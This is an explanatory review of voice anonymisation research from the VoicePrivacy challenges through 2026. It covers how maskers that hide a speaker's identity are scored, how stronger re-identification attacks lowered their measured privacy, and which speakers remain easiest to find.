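If the patient's eight-word sentence comes out as "My niece hurts when I climb stairs", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 2/8, or 25%.

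In 2022 the organisers retrained the transcription software on each team's masked speech, and it then transcribed some masked recordings more accurately than the originals. Panariello thinks the retrained software benefited indirectly from the extra speech used to build the maskers. In 2024 the organisers used software trained only on unmasked speech, which is also a fairer test for a hospital that wants to use an existing transcription program.

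A low word error rate doesn't guarantee that people can follow the speech easily. In the 2022 listening tests, transcription accuracy had a correlation of only 0.14 with listeners' ratings of intelligibility. Listeners rated some perfectly transcribed recordings near zero.

The second utility score in 2024 was emotion recognition. It replaced a 2022 rule that the pitch of masked speech had to correlate with the pitch of the original at above 0.3. A system that transcribed and resynthesised the speech only just passed, with 0.36. Panariello raised that system's score to 0.83 only by realigning the timing of its pitch curve, so the measure was a poor indicator of whether the expression had survived.

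For the emotion test, teams masked recordings of ten actors from IEMOCAP, a set of improvised and scripted conversations. Software trained on unmasked speech labelled each recording as neutral, sad, angry or happy. The score is the average of the four recall rates $R_i$, where recall is the share of recordings with a given emotion that the software labels correctly:

$$\text{UAR}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}R_i$$

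UAR stands for unweighted average recall. If 70 of 100 recordings were neutral, software that always answered "neutral" would be right 70% of the time. Its recall would be 100% for neutral and zero for the other three emotions, so its UAR would be 25%, the same as random guessing.

The challenge tested privacy on recordings of audiobook readers and emotion on recordings of actors, so it did not measure whether a masker could hide a speaker's identity and keep the emotion in the same recording. An upset patient may be easier or harder to recognise than someone calmly reading a novel.

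### Why there were four privacy levels

Panariello gives the extreme examples of a masker that outputs random noise, which hides everybody but is useless, and one that returns the recording unchanged, which is perfectly useful but hides nobody. To rank real systems between these extremes on a single scale, the organisers would have to decide how much extra privacy justifies one more wrong word, which depends on who is sharing the recording and why.

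Panariello, Tomashenko and colleagues (2024) explain in *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge* that teams in the first edition each chose their own balance between privacy and utility, so they were effectively pursuing different goals. From 2022 the organisers set four minimum EERs and ranked the systems that met each one by utility. These minimums were 15, 20, 25 and 30% in 2022, and 10, 20, 30 and 40% in 2024. The 2024 edition ranked systems separately on word errors and emotion.

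Tomashenko and colleagues report that 28 submissions to the 2024 challenge reached the lowest level, 21 reached 20%, 15 reached 30% and six reached 40%. B1 and B2 reached none of the levels. B3 and B6 reached 20%, and B4 and B5 reached 30%.

### What the systems achieved

The table shows the results for the baselines and six submissions. T8 was a team at Johns Hopkins University, T9 was led by Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and T10 was led by Northwestern Polytechnical University in China. A good masker has a high EER, few word errors and a high emotion score. All three scores are percentages.

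| System | What it carries over from the speaker | EER | Word errors | Emotion (UAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated speech | Everything | 4.6 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| B1 | Detailed speech sounds, pitch | 6.1 | 2.9 | 42.8 |
| B2 | Everything except the positions of the resonances | 4.5 | 10.0 | 53.5 |
| B3 | Transcription, timing, altered pitch and loudness | 27.3 | 4.4 | 37.6 |
| B4 | Codes for the spoken content | 30.3 | 5.9 | 42.8 |
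| B5 | Rounded speech sounds, pitch | 34.3 | 4.4 | 38.2 |
| B6 | As B5, using a smaller network | 21.1 | 9.1 | 36.1 |
| T8-1 | Words only | 49.5 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| T8-2 | Close matches to each slice of sound | 6.9 | 3.1 | 56.7 |
| T8-5 | Random mix of T8-1 and T8-2 | 41.3 | 3.2 | 47.1 |
| T9 | Speech sounds, emotion features | 34.5 | 2.4 | 61.0 |
| T10-1 | Spoken content, pitch, emotion features | 36.9 | 2.6 | 64.5 |
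| T10-2 | As T10-1, with a more random voice | 40.4 | 3.2 | 60.8 |

Rounding the speech sounds seems to improve privacy greatly. B1 and B6 use similar types of network to describe the sounds, but B6, which rounds them, had more than three times B1's EER. It also had three times as many word errors, presumably because rounding blurs differences between words as well as between speakers. B5 did better than B6 on all three scores, so a masker with a better speech network can improve both privacy and utility.

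The pitch curve may identify people too, though the evidence is mixed. A team led by Nanyang Technological University smoothed the pitch curve in B5 and raised the EER from 34.3% to 42.8%, with almost no change in word errors or emotion recognition. But when the team also added random noise to the smoothed curve, the EER fell to 33.1%. Extra noise should not make people easier to recognise, so part of the apparent gain from smoothing may come from a poorly trained attacker.

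T8-1 passes on only the words. It transcribes the speech with Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, and has a synthetic voice read out the text. Nothing about how the person spoke reaches the output, which explains the EER of nearly 50%. The scoring software still transcribed more than 96% of the words correctly, but its emotion score was close to chance, and it recognised almost none of the sad recordings. A hospital that needs only the patient's words could publish the transcript instead.

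Adding emotion back to this kind of system is difficult. Another team, T30, tried to do this with synthesiser inputs based on the original pitch and on typical patterns for each emotion. Its system had an EER of 46.3% and an emotion score of 29.4%, both slightly worse than T8-1's.

T8-2 replaces each slice of the patient's speech with the average of the four most similar slices from another person's recordings. This keeps much of the emotion, but the EER is only 6.9%, probably because the closest matches preserve much of how she speaks as well as what she says.

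The Johns Hopkins team then combined the two methods in T8-5, which sends a random 40% of recordings through T8-1 and the rest through T8-2. Its emotion score of 47.1% is close to the weighted average of the two, 46.3%. If the attacker did as well on each part as before, the EER should be about 24%, but it was 41.3%. The mixture probably disrupted the recogniser's training, since 40% of its training recordings contained no trace of the speaker's voice.

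An attacker could avoid that confusion. The two methods use different synthesisers, so software could probably tell their outputs apart, and the attacker could then focus on the 60% of recordings from T8-2. In a long interview, most of the patient's sentences would have the weaker protection. The 41.3% therefore makes T8-5 look safer than it is.

T9 shows that a masker can keep emotion without giving up most of its privacy. It builds the new voice by blending speech features from four randomly chosen people, then adds emotion features computed from the original recording. Its output had the fewest word errors of any submission and the best emotion score among the systems that followed the rules at the first three levels, but its EER of 34.5% was too low for the top level.

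The T10 systems show the trade-off most directly, because they differ mainly in one setting. The pseudo-speaker's embedding is a mixture of an average voice $\bar s$ and a random one $\hat s$:

$$s=w\,\bar s+(1-w)\,\hat s$$

Lowering $w$ from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the EER from 36.9% to 40.4%, but it also raised word errors from 2.6% to 3.2% and lowered the emotion score from 64.5% to 60.8%. T10-2 had by far the best emotion score at the top level, but the team had not masked the attacker's training recordings in the same way as the test recordings. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this may have weakened the attacker and inflated the EER. Among systems that followed the rules, T8-5 had the best emotion score at that level, at 47.1%.

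Even for systems that followed the rules, the EER depends on which attacker the organisers chose. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries in a later competition to build better attackers lowered EERs by 25–44%.

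## Stronger attacks on masked voices, 2025 to 2026

The equal error rates (EERs) in the 2024 challenge came from a single attacker designed by the organisers. A different attacker might do better, so *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) defines a masker's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves against it. In late 2024 the organisers invited teams to break seven of the maskers. By March 2026, the lowest published EERs for these seven were 43–83% below the original figures.

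### The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge

Three of the seven maskers were the baselines B3, B4 and B5, and the other four were entries from the 2024 challenge. T8-5 is the Johns Hopkins mixture, and T10-2 is the emotion-preserving system from Northwestern Polytechnical University. T12-5 is B5 with a smoothed pitch curve. T25-1 combines B5's rounded speech sounds with emotion transferred from recordings of the pseudo-speaker.

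Tomashenko and colleagues gave the teams everything a semi-informed attacker could expect to have: the masked test recordings, the enrolment and training recordings in both clear and masked form, a description of each masker, and its software where available. Of the 41 registered teams, 11 submitted results, for a total of 55 attacks.

The best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points. The table compares them with the standard attacker from 2024. The 40.4% for T10-2 comes from the 2024 challenge. The other figures for individual maskers come from *VoxATtack* (Aloradi, Gaznepoglu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper about another attack.

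| Masker | EER, standard attacker (%) | EER, best entry (%) | Fall in points | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3 | 20.5 | 6.8 | 25 |
| B4 | 30.3 | 19.5 | 10.8 | 36 |
| B5 | 34.3 | 25.5 | 8.8 | 26 |
| T8-5 | 41.3 | 24.9 | 16.4 | 40 |
| T10-2 | 40.4 | 22.6 | 17.8 | 44 |
| T12-5 | 42.8 | 25.5 | 17.3 | 40 |
| T25-1 | 42.1 | 27.7 | 14.4 | 34 |

One team had the best attack on every masker except T8-5. It started with a network that could already recognise speakers from clear speech, and adapted it to each masker with a technique called LoRA. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a grid of numbers, $W$. LoRA leaves that grid alone and learns a small correction to it:

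$$W'=W+BA$$

Here $B$ is a tall, narrow grid and $A$ is a short, wide one. If $W$ has 512 rows and 512 columns, it contains 262,144 numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain only 8,192. With so few numbers to adjust, the network has less room to memorise the 921 people in the masked training data. It also keeps most of what it learned from clear speech, whereas the standard attacker had learned from masked speech alone.

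The team that did best against T8-5 trained on a mixture of clear and masked speech. Its EER of 24.9% is close to the 24% expected if T8-5's random mixing of two methods does not confuse the attacker. The pitch smoothing in T12-5 had seemed to add more than eight points to B5's EER, but it added nothing against the best attack, and both maskers ended at 25.5%.

Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overestimated the protection, but that the best maskers still protect people moderately, with an EER above 25%. The first claim is well supported. In their report on the 2024 challenge, they note that systems that had met the 40% privacy level met only the 20% level against the best attacks. The second claim already held by only a narrow margin, since just three of the seven maskers stayed above 25%, two of them by half a point.

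Some of the fall in EER came from fixing the standard attacker rather than from new ideas. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, found that the attacker's training did not converge properly under the official settings. Aloradi and colleagues used the same type of network with different settings and lowered the EER for T12-5 from 42.8% to 26.8%. They credit the settings, but they had also pre-trained their network on unmasked celebrity speech.

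### The lengths of speech sounds

B3 leaves the length of every speech sound, or phoneme, unchanged. Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, built an attacker that uses only the sequence of phonemes and their lengths. It describes the $k$-th sound in a recording with 336 numbers, one for each type of phoneme:

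$$v_i(k)=\begin{cases}\text{length of sound } k & \text{if it is phoneme } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the "ee" in "knee" lasts 12 time steps, the number for that sound is 12 and the other 335 are zero. A network trained on clear speech from 2,338 people turns the whole sequence into an embedding.

The table gives EERs for LibriSpeech recordings masked with B3. The attacker had equal numbers of masked recordings from the known speaker and the unknown one. The second column shows a simpler attack that compares each person's average phoneme lengths, and the last shows an ordinary adapted attacker that uses the masked sound.

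| Recordings on each side | Average lengths | Sequence of lengths | Masked sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 30.0 | 22.9 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 25.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

With eight recordings, phoneme lengths were almost as revealing as the sound itself, and the attacker did not need to train on masked speech to use them. The bottom row also shows that the challenge scores, which rest on single masked recordings, can understate the risk to someone whose whole interview is shared. An EER of 23% with one recording can fall to 2% with eight.

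The researchers used exact transcripts to locate each phoneme; automatic transcription would introduce errors. A sequence of phonemes also spells out the words, so the network may have learned partly from what people said. Average phoneme lengths are closer to a pure test of timing, and identification was much less accurate with them.

### Rhythm, intonation and accent

Maskers mainly replace timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different when they sing the same note. Bakari and colleagues trained recognisers to identify speakers without it. They ran more than a million celebrity recordings through voice-conversion software, which gave each one a randomly chosen new voice but kept its timing, and trained the recognisers to identify the original speakers. Because the new voices did not help identify the speakers, the recognisers had to rely on what remained, such as rhythm, intonation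 and accent.

Their best recognisers used WavLM, a large general-purpose speech network. On clear speech, the version trained on converted voices did worse than the version trained on ordinary recordings, with an EER of 7.8% compared with 0.4%. When the attacker masked the enrolment recordings but did not train on masked speech, the version trained on converted voices did better against B4, with an EER of 32.0% compared with 44.5%.

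The difference almost vanished once both versions had trained on B4's output, with EERs of 14.5% and 14.8%. An adapted attacker apparently learns to use these cues without special preparation. The better of the two adapted versions also beat the best challenge entry against every masker except T10-2. By August 2025, published attacks had reduced the EERs of all seven maskers to below 25%, and the more reassuring half of the organisers' conclusion no longer held.

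The experiment cannot show how much rhythm, intonation or accent contributes on its own. Bakari and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the original timbre may have survived the conversion.

### Word choice

A masker has to preserve the words, because most people who share speech want somebody to understand or transcribe it. VoxATtack exploits this by combining a voice recogniser with BERT, a language model that turns a transcript into an embedding. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the sound and $e_t$ the embedding of the text, the attacker uses

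$$e=[\gamma_a e_a,\ \gamma_t e_t]$$

where the brackets mean that it joins the two lists end to end. The confidence scores $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and the network sets them separately for each recording. If the sound is uninformative, the text can count for more.

Adding the text lowered the EER by 0.7 points (B4) to 3.3 points (T8-5). The drop was plausibly largest for T8-5 because some of its recordings contain no trace of the speaker except the words.

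Aloradi and colleagues then used the transcripts alone, without any sound, and got an EER of 35.8%. This was lower than the standard attacker had achieved with the audio from any of the four team entries. The result also casts doubt on T8-1, the 2024 system that had a synthetic voice read out a transcript and scored 49.5%. If the words alone can bring the EER down to about 36%, the standard attacker missed identifying information in the words that T8-1 preserved.

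However, the words may be unusually revealing in this test because LibriSpeech's volunteers read different books, so two recordings that mention the same characters probably come from the same reader. Aloradi and colleagues attribute the result to similar topics, but add that filler words such as "um" and phrases such as "well, I mean" can identify people in ordinary speech.

### DAST: learning from converted voices first

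Most attackers need a large amount of speech processed by the masker they are attacking. In March 2026, Arefeen, Miao and colleagues tried to reduce that need in *DAST*. Voice-conversion software alters speech in much the same way as a masker, and large collections of converted speech already exist.

DAST processes each recording in two forms, as a spectrum of frequencies and as WavLM features, and combines the results. Its training has three stages:

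- It learns to tell people apart from more than a million clear recordings of 5,944 speakers.
- It learns to do the same with 2.6 million recordings altered by eight voice-conversion systems, none of which is among the seven maskers.
- It trains briefly on speech from the masker under attack.

The table gives EERs for the test recordings. The WavLM column shows the better of Bakari and colleagues' two adapted recognisers. The last three columns show DAST without the third stage, then with a tenth of the masked training recordings, then with all of them.

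| Masker | VoxATtack | Adapted WavLM | DAST, no masked speech | DAST, 10% | DAST, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 19.9 | 17.4 | 21.4 | 17.9 | 15.7 |
| B4 | 18.4 | 14.5 | 18.1 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| B5 | 24.3 | 22.5 | 27.3 | 21.8 | 19.2 |
| T8-5 | 24.5 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| T10-2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| T12-5 | 25.1 | 23.9 | 27.8 | 20.7 | 18.9 |
| T25-1 | 30.3 | 24.1 | 29.9 | 23.9 | 20.8 |

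Even when trained without any speech from the target masker, DAST came within 2.5 points of the best challenge entry, or beat it, for every masker except T8-5. A hospital therefore gains little by making it hard for an attacker to produce masked training data in bulk. The attacker still has to mask the enrolment recordings, but that takes a handful of files rather than 100,000.

Arefeen and colleagues say that a tenth of the data is enough to beat earlier attackers on all seven maskers. Their comparison leaves out the WavLM recognisers and lists four of VoxATtack's results under the wrong maskers. With the right figures, the 10% version beats every earlier attacker on all the maskers except B3 and T8-5. The full version beats them on all except T8-5, where several earlier attackers did better.

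T10-2 fell from 40.4% to about 7%, although attackers that trained only on its own output did much worse. Arefeen and colleagues suggest that this is because one of the eight conversion systems resembles T10-2. Another likely cause is that the T10-2 team's masked training recordings did not match its masked test recordings, which would have misled attackers trained on them. Other results fit this. One of Bakari and colleagues' recognisers, trained on converted LibriSpeech and never on T10-2's output, reached 14.4%, and VoxATtack improved by more than eight points when it also trained on B4's output. The 14.4% result makes it hard to believe Bakari and colleagues' guess that T10-2 was especially good at hiding rhythm and accent.

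### What changed in the VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge

The organisers adopted a DAST-type attacker for the fourth challenge, which opened in March 2026. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, sets out two other changes. The attacker now also compares recordings of men with recordings of women, because someone who hears a masked voice does not know whether the masker changed the speaker's apparent sex. A second track requires one masker to handle French, Spanish, English and German. The four privacy levels are unchanged.

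The new test changed the order of the baselines as well as their scores.

| Baseline | EER in 2024 (%) | EER in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated speech | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| B2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| B3 | 27.3 | 16.9 |
| B4 | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| B5 | 34.3 | 21.3 |

B4 looked safer than B3 on the 2024 figures but now looks weaker. The added comparisons between men and women account for part of the fall, because male and female voices are easier to tell apart, but DAST had already reached similar figures without those comparisons.

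One of the multilingual baselines, BM3, transcribes the speech and synthesises it again without using the original pitch, loudness or timing. Its EERs were between 46% and 47% in French, Spanish and German, which is close to chance, but only 23% in English. The words are the most likely remaining clue, and the attacker may have been able to use them only in English because it had earlier been trained on converted English audiobooks. BM3's speech also had a transcription error rate of 22%, against 6% for untreated speech, and its emotion score was no better than guessing.

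Teams had until 30 June 2026 to submit, and the organisers planned to present the results at a workshop alongside the Interspeech conference in Sydney. As of early December, they do not appear to have published the results, so it is unclear whether any new masker can preserve emotion and still reach 40% against the stronger attacker.

### Do the results depend on audiobooks?

In *VoxAnon*, Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026) offer the best available check on the audiobook problem. They used VoxCeleb, a collection of online celebrity videos with several videos of each person. For each speaker, they measured how similar the videos were in content, then took the test and enrolment recordings from the least similar pair with enough speech. This meant an attacker could no longer rely on both recordings being about the same thing.

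They also cite earlier research which found that LibriSpeech readers can be identified by their vocabulary even after masking, and that this risk is lower for spontaneous speech. Their own results are consistent with this. The table compares the 2026 attacker's EERs on the two collections.

| Collection | Untreated | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 3.9 | 16.9 | 14.3 | 21.3 |
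| VoxAnon (videos on different topics) | 3.6 | 28.4 | 19.0 | 29.4 |

Masked voices were between 5 and 12 points harder to match in the videos than in LibriSpeech. The attacker recognised untreated voices about equally well in both collections, so the videos were not harder in general. Shared vocabulary probably explains some of the gap, but other differences may also contribute. Dufour and colleagues gave the attacker only five enrolment recordings per person for the videos, against about 15 in LibriSpeech, and trained it on different speakers. The converted speech in its earlier training also came from LibriSpeech readers, which would help it with audiobooks.

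LibriSpeech therefore seems to exaggerate the risk, but changing the topic does not remove it. B4's EER of 19% is still far below the baseline's 30% in 2024, when the attacker used audiobooks. The hospital's patient falls between these two cases, because she speaks spontaneously but may describe the same knee and stairs in every interview.

### Spoiling the attacker's reference recordings

An adapted attacker needs clear recordings of the people it is looking for, called enrolment recordings, and often finds them on social media. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes spoiling these recordings by altering them before anyone posts them. The defence does not change the attacker's training data.

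It exploits the step in which B4 and B5 round each slice of sound to an entry in a fixed list. The software adds faint noise $\delta$ to the clear recording and adjusts it to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|h_t-h_t^{\delta}\right|_1$$

Here $h_t$ is the set of numbers the masker computes for slice $t$ of the original recording, and $h_t^{\delta}$ is the set for the same slice with the noise added. When the two are far enough apart, the masker picks a different entry from the list. The noisy recording still sounds normal, but when the attacker runs it through the masker to compare it with the masked interview, most of the speech sounds come out wrong and the result is largely unintelligible.

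Against the 2026 attacker, noise at the strongest of three limits raised the EER from 14.3% to 44.5% for B4 and from 21.3% to 47.4% for B5. At the weakest limit, the EER rose only to 20.0% for B4 and 26.3% for B5. The strongest noise raised transcription errors in the clear recordings only slightly for B5, from 1.9% to 2.2%, but to 7.0% for B4.

Panariello and colleagues tested an attacker who expects the noise and tries to remove it. They ran the test on B4, the weaker of the two maskers. Two methods, light random noise and a general audio-cleaning model, left the EER at 20–22%, still above the undefended 14.3%. A third method, DAP, uses a diffusion model trained on speech with this kind of noise and almost completely cancelled the defence at all three limits. The researchers argue that the defence still makes an attack take more work, which is true, but a patient cannot assume that an attacker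 won't run one more model.

The defence also has to cover every clear recording the attacker might find, including old videos and voice messages, and each recording needs noise designed for a particular masker. An attacker might avoid the defence by leaving the reference recordings unmasked. One of Bakari and colleagues' recognisers compared clear reference recordings directly with speech masked by B4 and had an EER of 28.1%, making it a weaker attack than the best adapted one. The noise takes effect inside the masker, and nobody has tested whether it would also disrupt a recogniser that uses unmasked reference recordings.

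## The risk to one speaker among many

In 2025 the US standards agency NIST tested five programs that mask a speaker's voice in real time, for uses such as phone calls. Four came from teams funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and the fifth was a baseline. Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* that all five left traces of identity. An attacker did only slightly better than guessing against the best program, but against the worst, the right speaker was among the top 50 candidates in 45% of searches.

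The test used 2,983 stretches of speech from 223 native speakers of American English. NIST measured the equal error rate (EER), how often a search found the right speaker, and how far the masked embeddings as a group kept the arrangement of the clear ones. The third measure matters because a masker might move every embedding in the same way. Ordinary matching would then fail, but the pattern of who sounds like whom would survive. One check looks for the single rotation $R$ that brings the masked embeddings $y_i$ as close as possible to the clear ones $x_i$:

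$$\min_R\sum_i\|R\,y_i-x_i\|^2$$

An attacker with enough matched pairs could learn such a rotation and undo it. A related check finds combinations of numbers in the masked embeddings that rise and fall with combinations in the clear ones. The last column of the table gives that correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. The EERs are averages over three recognisers and two pseudo-speakers per person.

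| Masker | EER (%) | Right speaker first (%) | Right speaker in top 50 (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 0.5 | 21.5 | 0.46 |
| VOXLET | 34.6 | 12.3 | 45.1 | 0.63 |
| Baseline | 35.0 | 3.0 | 24.8 | 0.88 |
| RASP | 35.7 | 3.0 | 24.9 | 0.85 |
| SHADOW | 43.9 | 0.9 | 11.4 | 0.60 |
| PHORTRESS | 48.6 | 0.7 | 10.5 | 0.76 |

VOXLET, the baseline and RASP have almost the same equal error rate (EER), yet a search ranked the right speaker first four times as often with VOXLET as with the other two. However, VOXLET looks safer than both on the correlation measure.

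The 45% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a random list of 50 would include the right speaker 21.5% of the time. That rate is high because the candidates appear to have been recordings rather than people, with about 13 recordings per speaker. SHADOW and PHORTRESS scored below 21.5%, but this does not make them safer than perfect masking. A recogniser tends to list many recordings of the same few people, so its top 50 probably covers fewer speakers than a random 50 would. The first-place figures, where VOXLET's 12.3% is about 26 times the rate expected by chance, avoid this problem.

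None of the recognisers had trained on masked speech, so the figures for the best maskers are probably too favourable.

In a follow-up, *Beyond EER*, the same group (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2026) added recordings of native Spanish and Hindi speakers talking in English, and measured how well software could transcribe the masked speech. PHORTRESS again hid speakers' identities best, but transcripts of its output had a word error rate of 70%, rising to 82% for the Spanish speakers. VOXLET, which hid identities least well, had the lowest error rate, 24%.

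The follow-up also shows that masking can seem more effective than it is when the recognisers are weak. RASP's EER rose from 26% to 45% when the researchers tested the same 76 people at the lower sampling rate used for telephone speech. But at that rate, two of the four recognisers had EERs of 22% and 30% even on unmasked speech, instead of about 5%, so part of RASP's improvement came from the recognisers performing worse.

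### Searching with a stricter threshold

Suppose a masker has an EER of 25%, and an attacker searches a gallery of 1,000 people that includes the target. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the software flags about 250 wrong people, and it flags the target 75% of the time. Each flagged person has about a 0.3% chance of being the target, compared with 0.1% before the search, so the list is little use on its own.

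The attacker can choose a stricter threshold, though. That removes both wrong and right matches, and the EER does not show how quickly each kind disappears.

Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *VoxGuard*, measured this on speech masked with B5, one of the VoicePrivacy baselines. They compared two adapted attackers that differed only in how they used the reference recordings. One averaged the embeddings of each known person's recordings, as the VoicePrivacy tests do. The other kept the embeddings separate and used the one closest to the target recording. The last two columns give the share of true matches each attacker detected when the threshold was set to accept only one in 10,000 pairs of different people as a match.

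| Reference recordings per person | EER, average (%) | EER, closest (%) | Caught, average (%) | Caught, closest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36.3 | 35.1 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 60 | 35.9 | 31.3 | 0.4 | 28.0 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 20.8 | 0.3 | 52.8 |

With 30 recordings, the two attackers have nearly the same EER, but the closest-match attacker identifies about a hundred times as many people as the averaging attacker. In a search of 1,000 people, this threshold would produce a wrong match about once in ten searches. About 65% of the names from the closest-match attacker would then be right, compared with 2% from the averaging attacker. Most searches would produce no name, but an attacker who wants to expose anyone in a collection, rather than one particular person, can run more searches.

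The percentages are rough. The researchers tested 100,000 pairs, half of them from different people, so the strict threshold depends on about five false matches. At a threshold ten times looser, the rates still differed, at 1.2% and 19.3%. Some of the closest matches may also come from recordings made in the same session, with the same microphone and room as well as the same voice.

### Measuring a leak in bits

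Another way to avoid depending on one threshold is to record where the right person comes in the sorted list. Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, did this for the seven maskers from the attacker challenge. They ran many searches in a gallery of $N=40$ people and counted the share $p_j$ in which the right person came in place $j$. If the masking were perfect, every place would be equally likely and each share would be 1/40, or 2.5%. The information disclosed at place $j$, in bits, is

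$$\epsilon_j=\log_2(N\,p_j)$$

If the right person comes first in 5% of searches, twice the chance rate, the disclosure is one bit. At 10%, four times the chance rate, it is two bits.

Two voice-masking systems with equal error rates of about 41% gave very different results. An adapted attacker ranked the right person first in 4.6% of searches (0.9 bits) for T8-5, the Johns Hopkins mixture, and in 69.4% (4.8 bits) for T10-2, the emotion-preserving system.

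Chandra and colleagues suspect that the T10-2 team re-synthesised its enrolment recordings in the original voices instead of masking them. An attacker comparing these with masked test recordings would do badly, which would inflate the EER. The same fault could also inflate the 69.4%, because the researchers pooled enrolment and test recordings, and some searches may have matched one nearly unmasked recording with another. Neither number is a fair measure of T10-2. The later DAST attack, which reduced the EER to about 7%, is better evidence that T10-2 protects people poorly.

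Similarity rank disclosure still averages over many recordings, although some may reveal much more than others. In *Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure*, Šterns, Drossos and colleagues (2026) measure each masked recording separately. Their method converts a recording's similarity scores into the attacker's confidence that each person in the gallery is the speaker, then calculates how many bits of information the attacker has gained. Some of the best systems from the 2024 challenge had an EER of 48% but still disclosed up to one bit in a single recording, which doubles the attacker's chance of picking the right person.

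Doubling a small chance still leaves it small. A stranger searching 1,000 people would have a 0.2% chance of identifying the speaker instead of 0.1%. The hospital colleague with thirty candidates would have a one in 15 chance instead of one in 30, and would still probably be wrong.

Several recordings of a speaker could disclose much more than one. In *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2026) express disclosure in bits, partly because bits from independent sources can be added. If ten recordings each gave one independent bit, the attacker's chance of identifying the speaker would double ten times. It would then be 1,024 times higher, enough to single out one person in a thousand.

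The real gain should be smaller, because one bit was the worst case and most recordings reveal less. Recordings of one person also tend to repeat the same clues. If each of the ten reveals only that the speaker is a woman, the first rules out about half the gallery and the other nine add nothing. Ten extracts from one LibriSpeech audiobook would repeat much the same clue, the book itself. Franzreb found in *Content Leakage in Librispeech* that the book can reveal who is reading.

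### Which speakers are easiest to find

Extra masked recordings of the target helped attackers a great deal in the largest test of individual speakers. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) separately scored 4,949 people from Common Voice, a public collection of speech. For each person, the attacker ran 55 searches in galleries of 21 to 22,024 people, and the score was the share of searches that put the right person first. The researchers repeated this in 18 settings, combining two maskers (B3 and B5), three adapted recognisers, and one, three or five masked recordings of the target.

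Most people scored close to zero with one recording, but most scored 100% with five, meaning the attacker found them every time, even among 22,024 candidates.

Within each setting, the attacker found many people almost always and many others almost never. For each setting, the researchers listed the quarter of speakers who were easiest to find and the quarter who were hardest, to see whether the same people recurred. Only five people were among the easiest in all 18 settings, and 166 were among the hardest in all of them. But at least once, 87% of speakers were among the easiest and 92% were among the hardest. The researchers conclude that a speaker has no fixed level of risk, because the risk depends on the combination of attacker, masker and amount of speech.

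The 87% and 92% figures are misleadingly high because when most people score 100%, they tie for easiest, and the "easiest quarter" then includes far more than a quarter of them. The reverse happens when most people score near zero.

Comparisons that change only the recogniser or only the masker are more informative. The researchers measured the overlap between two lists of speakers by dividing the number of people on both lists by the number on either. For the speakers who were easiest to identify, the overlap averaged 0.39 when only the recogniser changed and 0.29 when only the masker changed. Two random lists, each holding a quarter of the speakers, would overlap by about 0.14. So some people tend to be easier to identify than others, but not reliably enough for a hospital to test its recordings against one attacker and assume that the patients it fails to identify are safe.

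Risk may also differ between groups. The VoxAnon test set of celebrity videos is balanced by gender, age, accent and pitch. Dufour and colleagues used it to test four attackers against three maskers, and speakers with US accents were the easiest to recognise in 10 of the 12 combinations. The widest gap was for one attack on B4, where the EER was 14.6% for US accents, 26.8% for Australian accents and 22.6% overall. But there were only 13 American and 12 Australian test speakers, so a few distinctive voices could account for much of the difference.

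The make-up of a test set can reverse which group is easier to recognise. With attackers trained on unbalanced data, men were easier to recognise than women in 75% of attack scenarios on the balanced test set. After the researchers halved the number of men in the test set, men were harder to recognise than women in 69% of scenarios.

Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation*, argue from problems like these that a privacy score always depends on the attacker and the recordings as well as the masker. They suggest publishing the raw similarity scores so that other researchers can apply new measures to old systems without the audio.

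### When the attacker knows where someone lives

All these tests assume that the attacker has only sound. Thiombiano and colleagues dropped that assumption. They assigned 22,024 Common Voice speakers invented addresses in Rutland, a small English county, and masked their speech with B1. The attacker then tried to write a rule that fitted exactly one person, such as "sounds at least this similar and lives in this area".

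A rule can do that by luck. In a group of 365 people, the rule "born on 3 March" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time. In general, a rule that fits one person in $n$ on average will fit exactly one with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}$$

which stays close to 37% unless the group is very small. The table shows an adapted attacker with a single recording of each target.

| What the attacker knows | Candidates left, on average | Chance of fitting exactly one by luck | Result |
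|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 12,800 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
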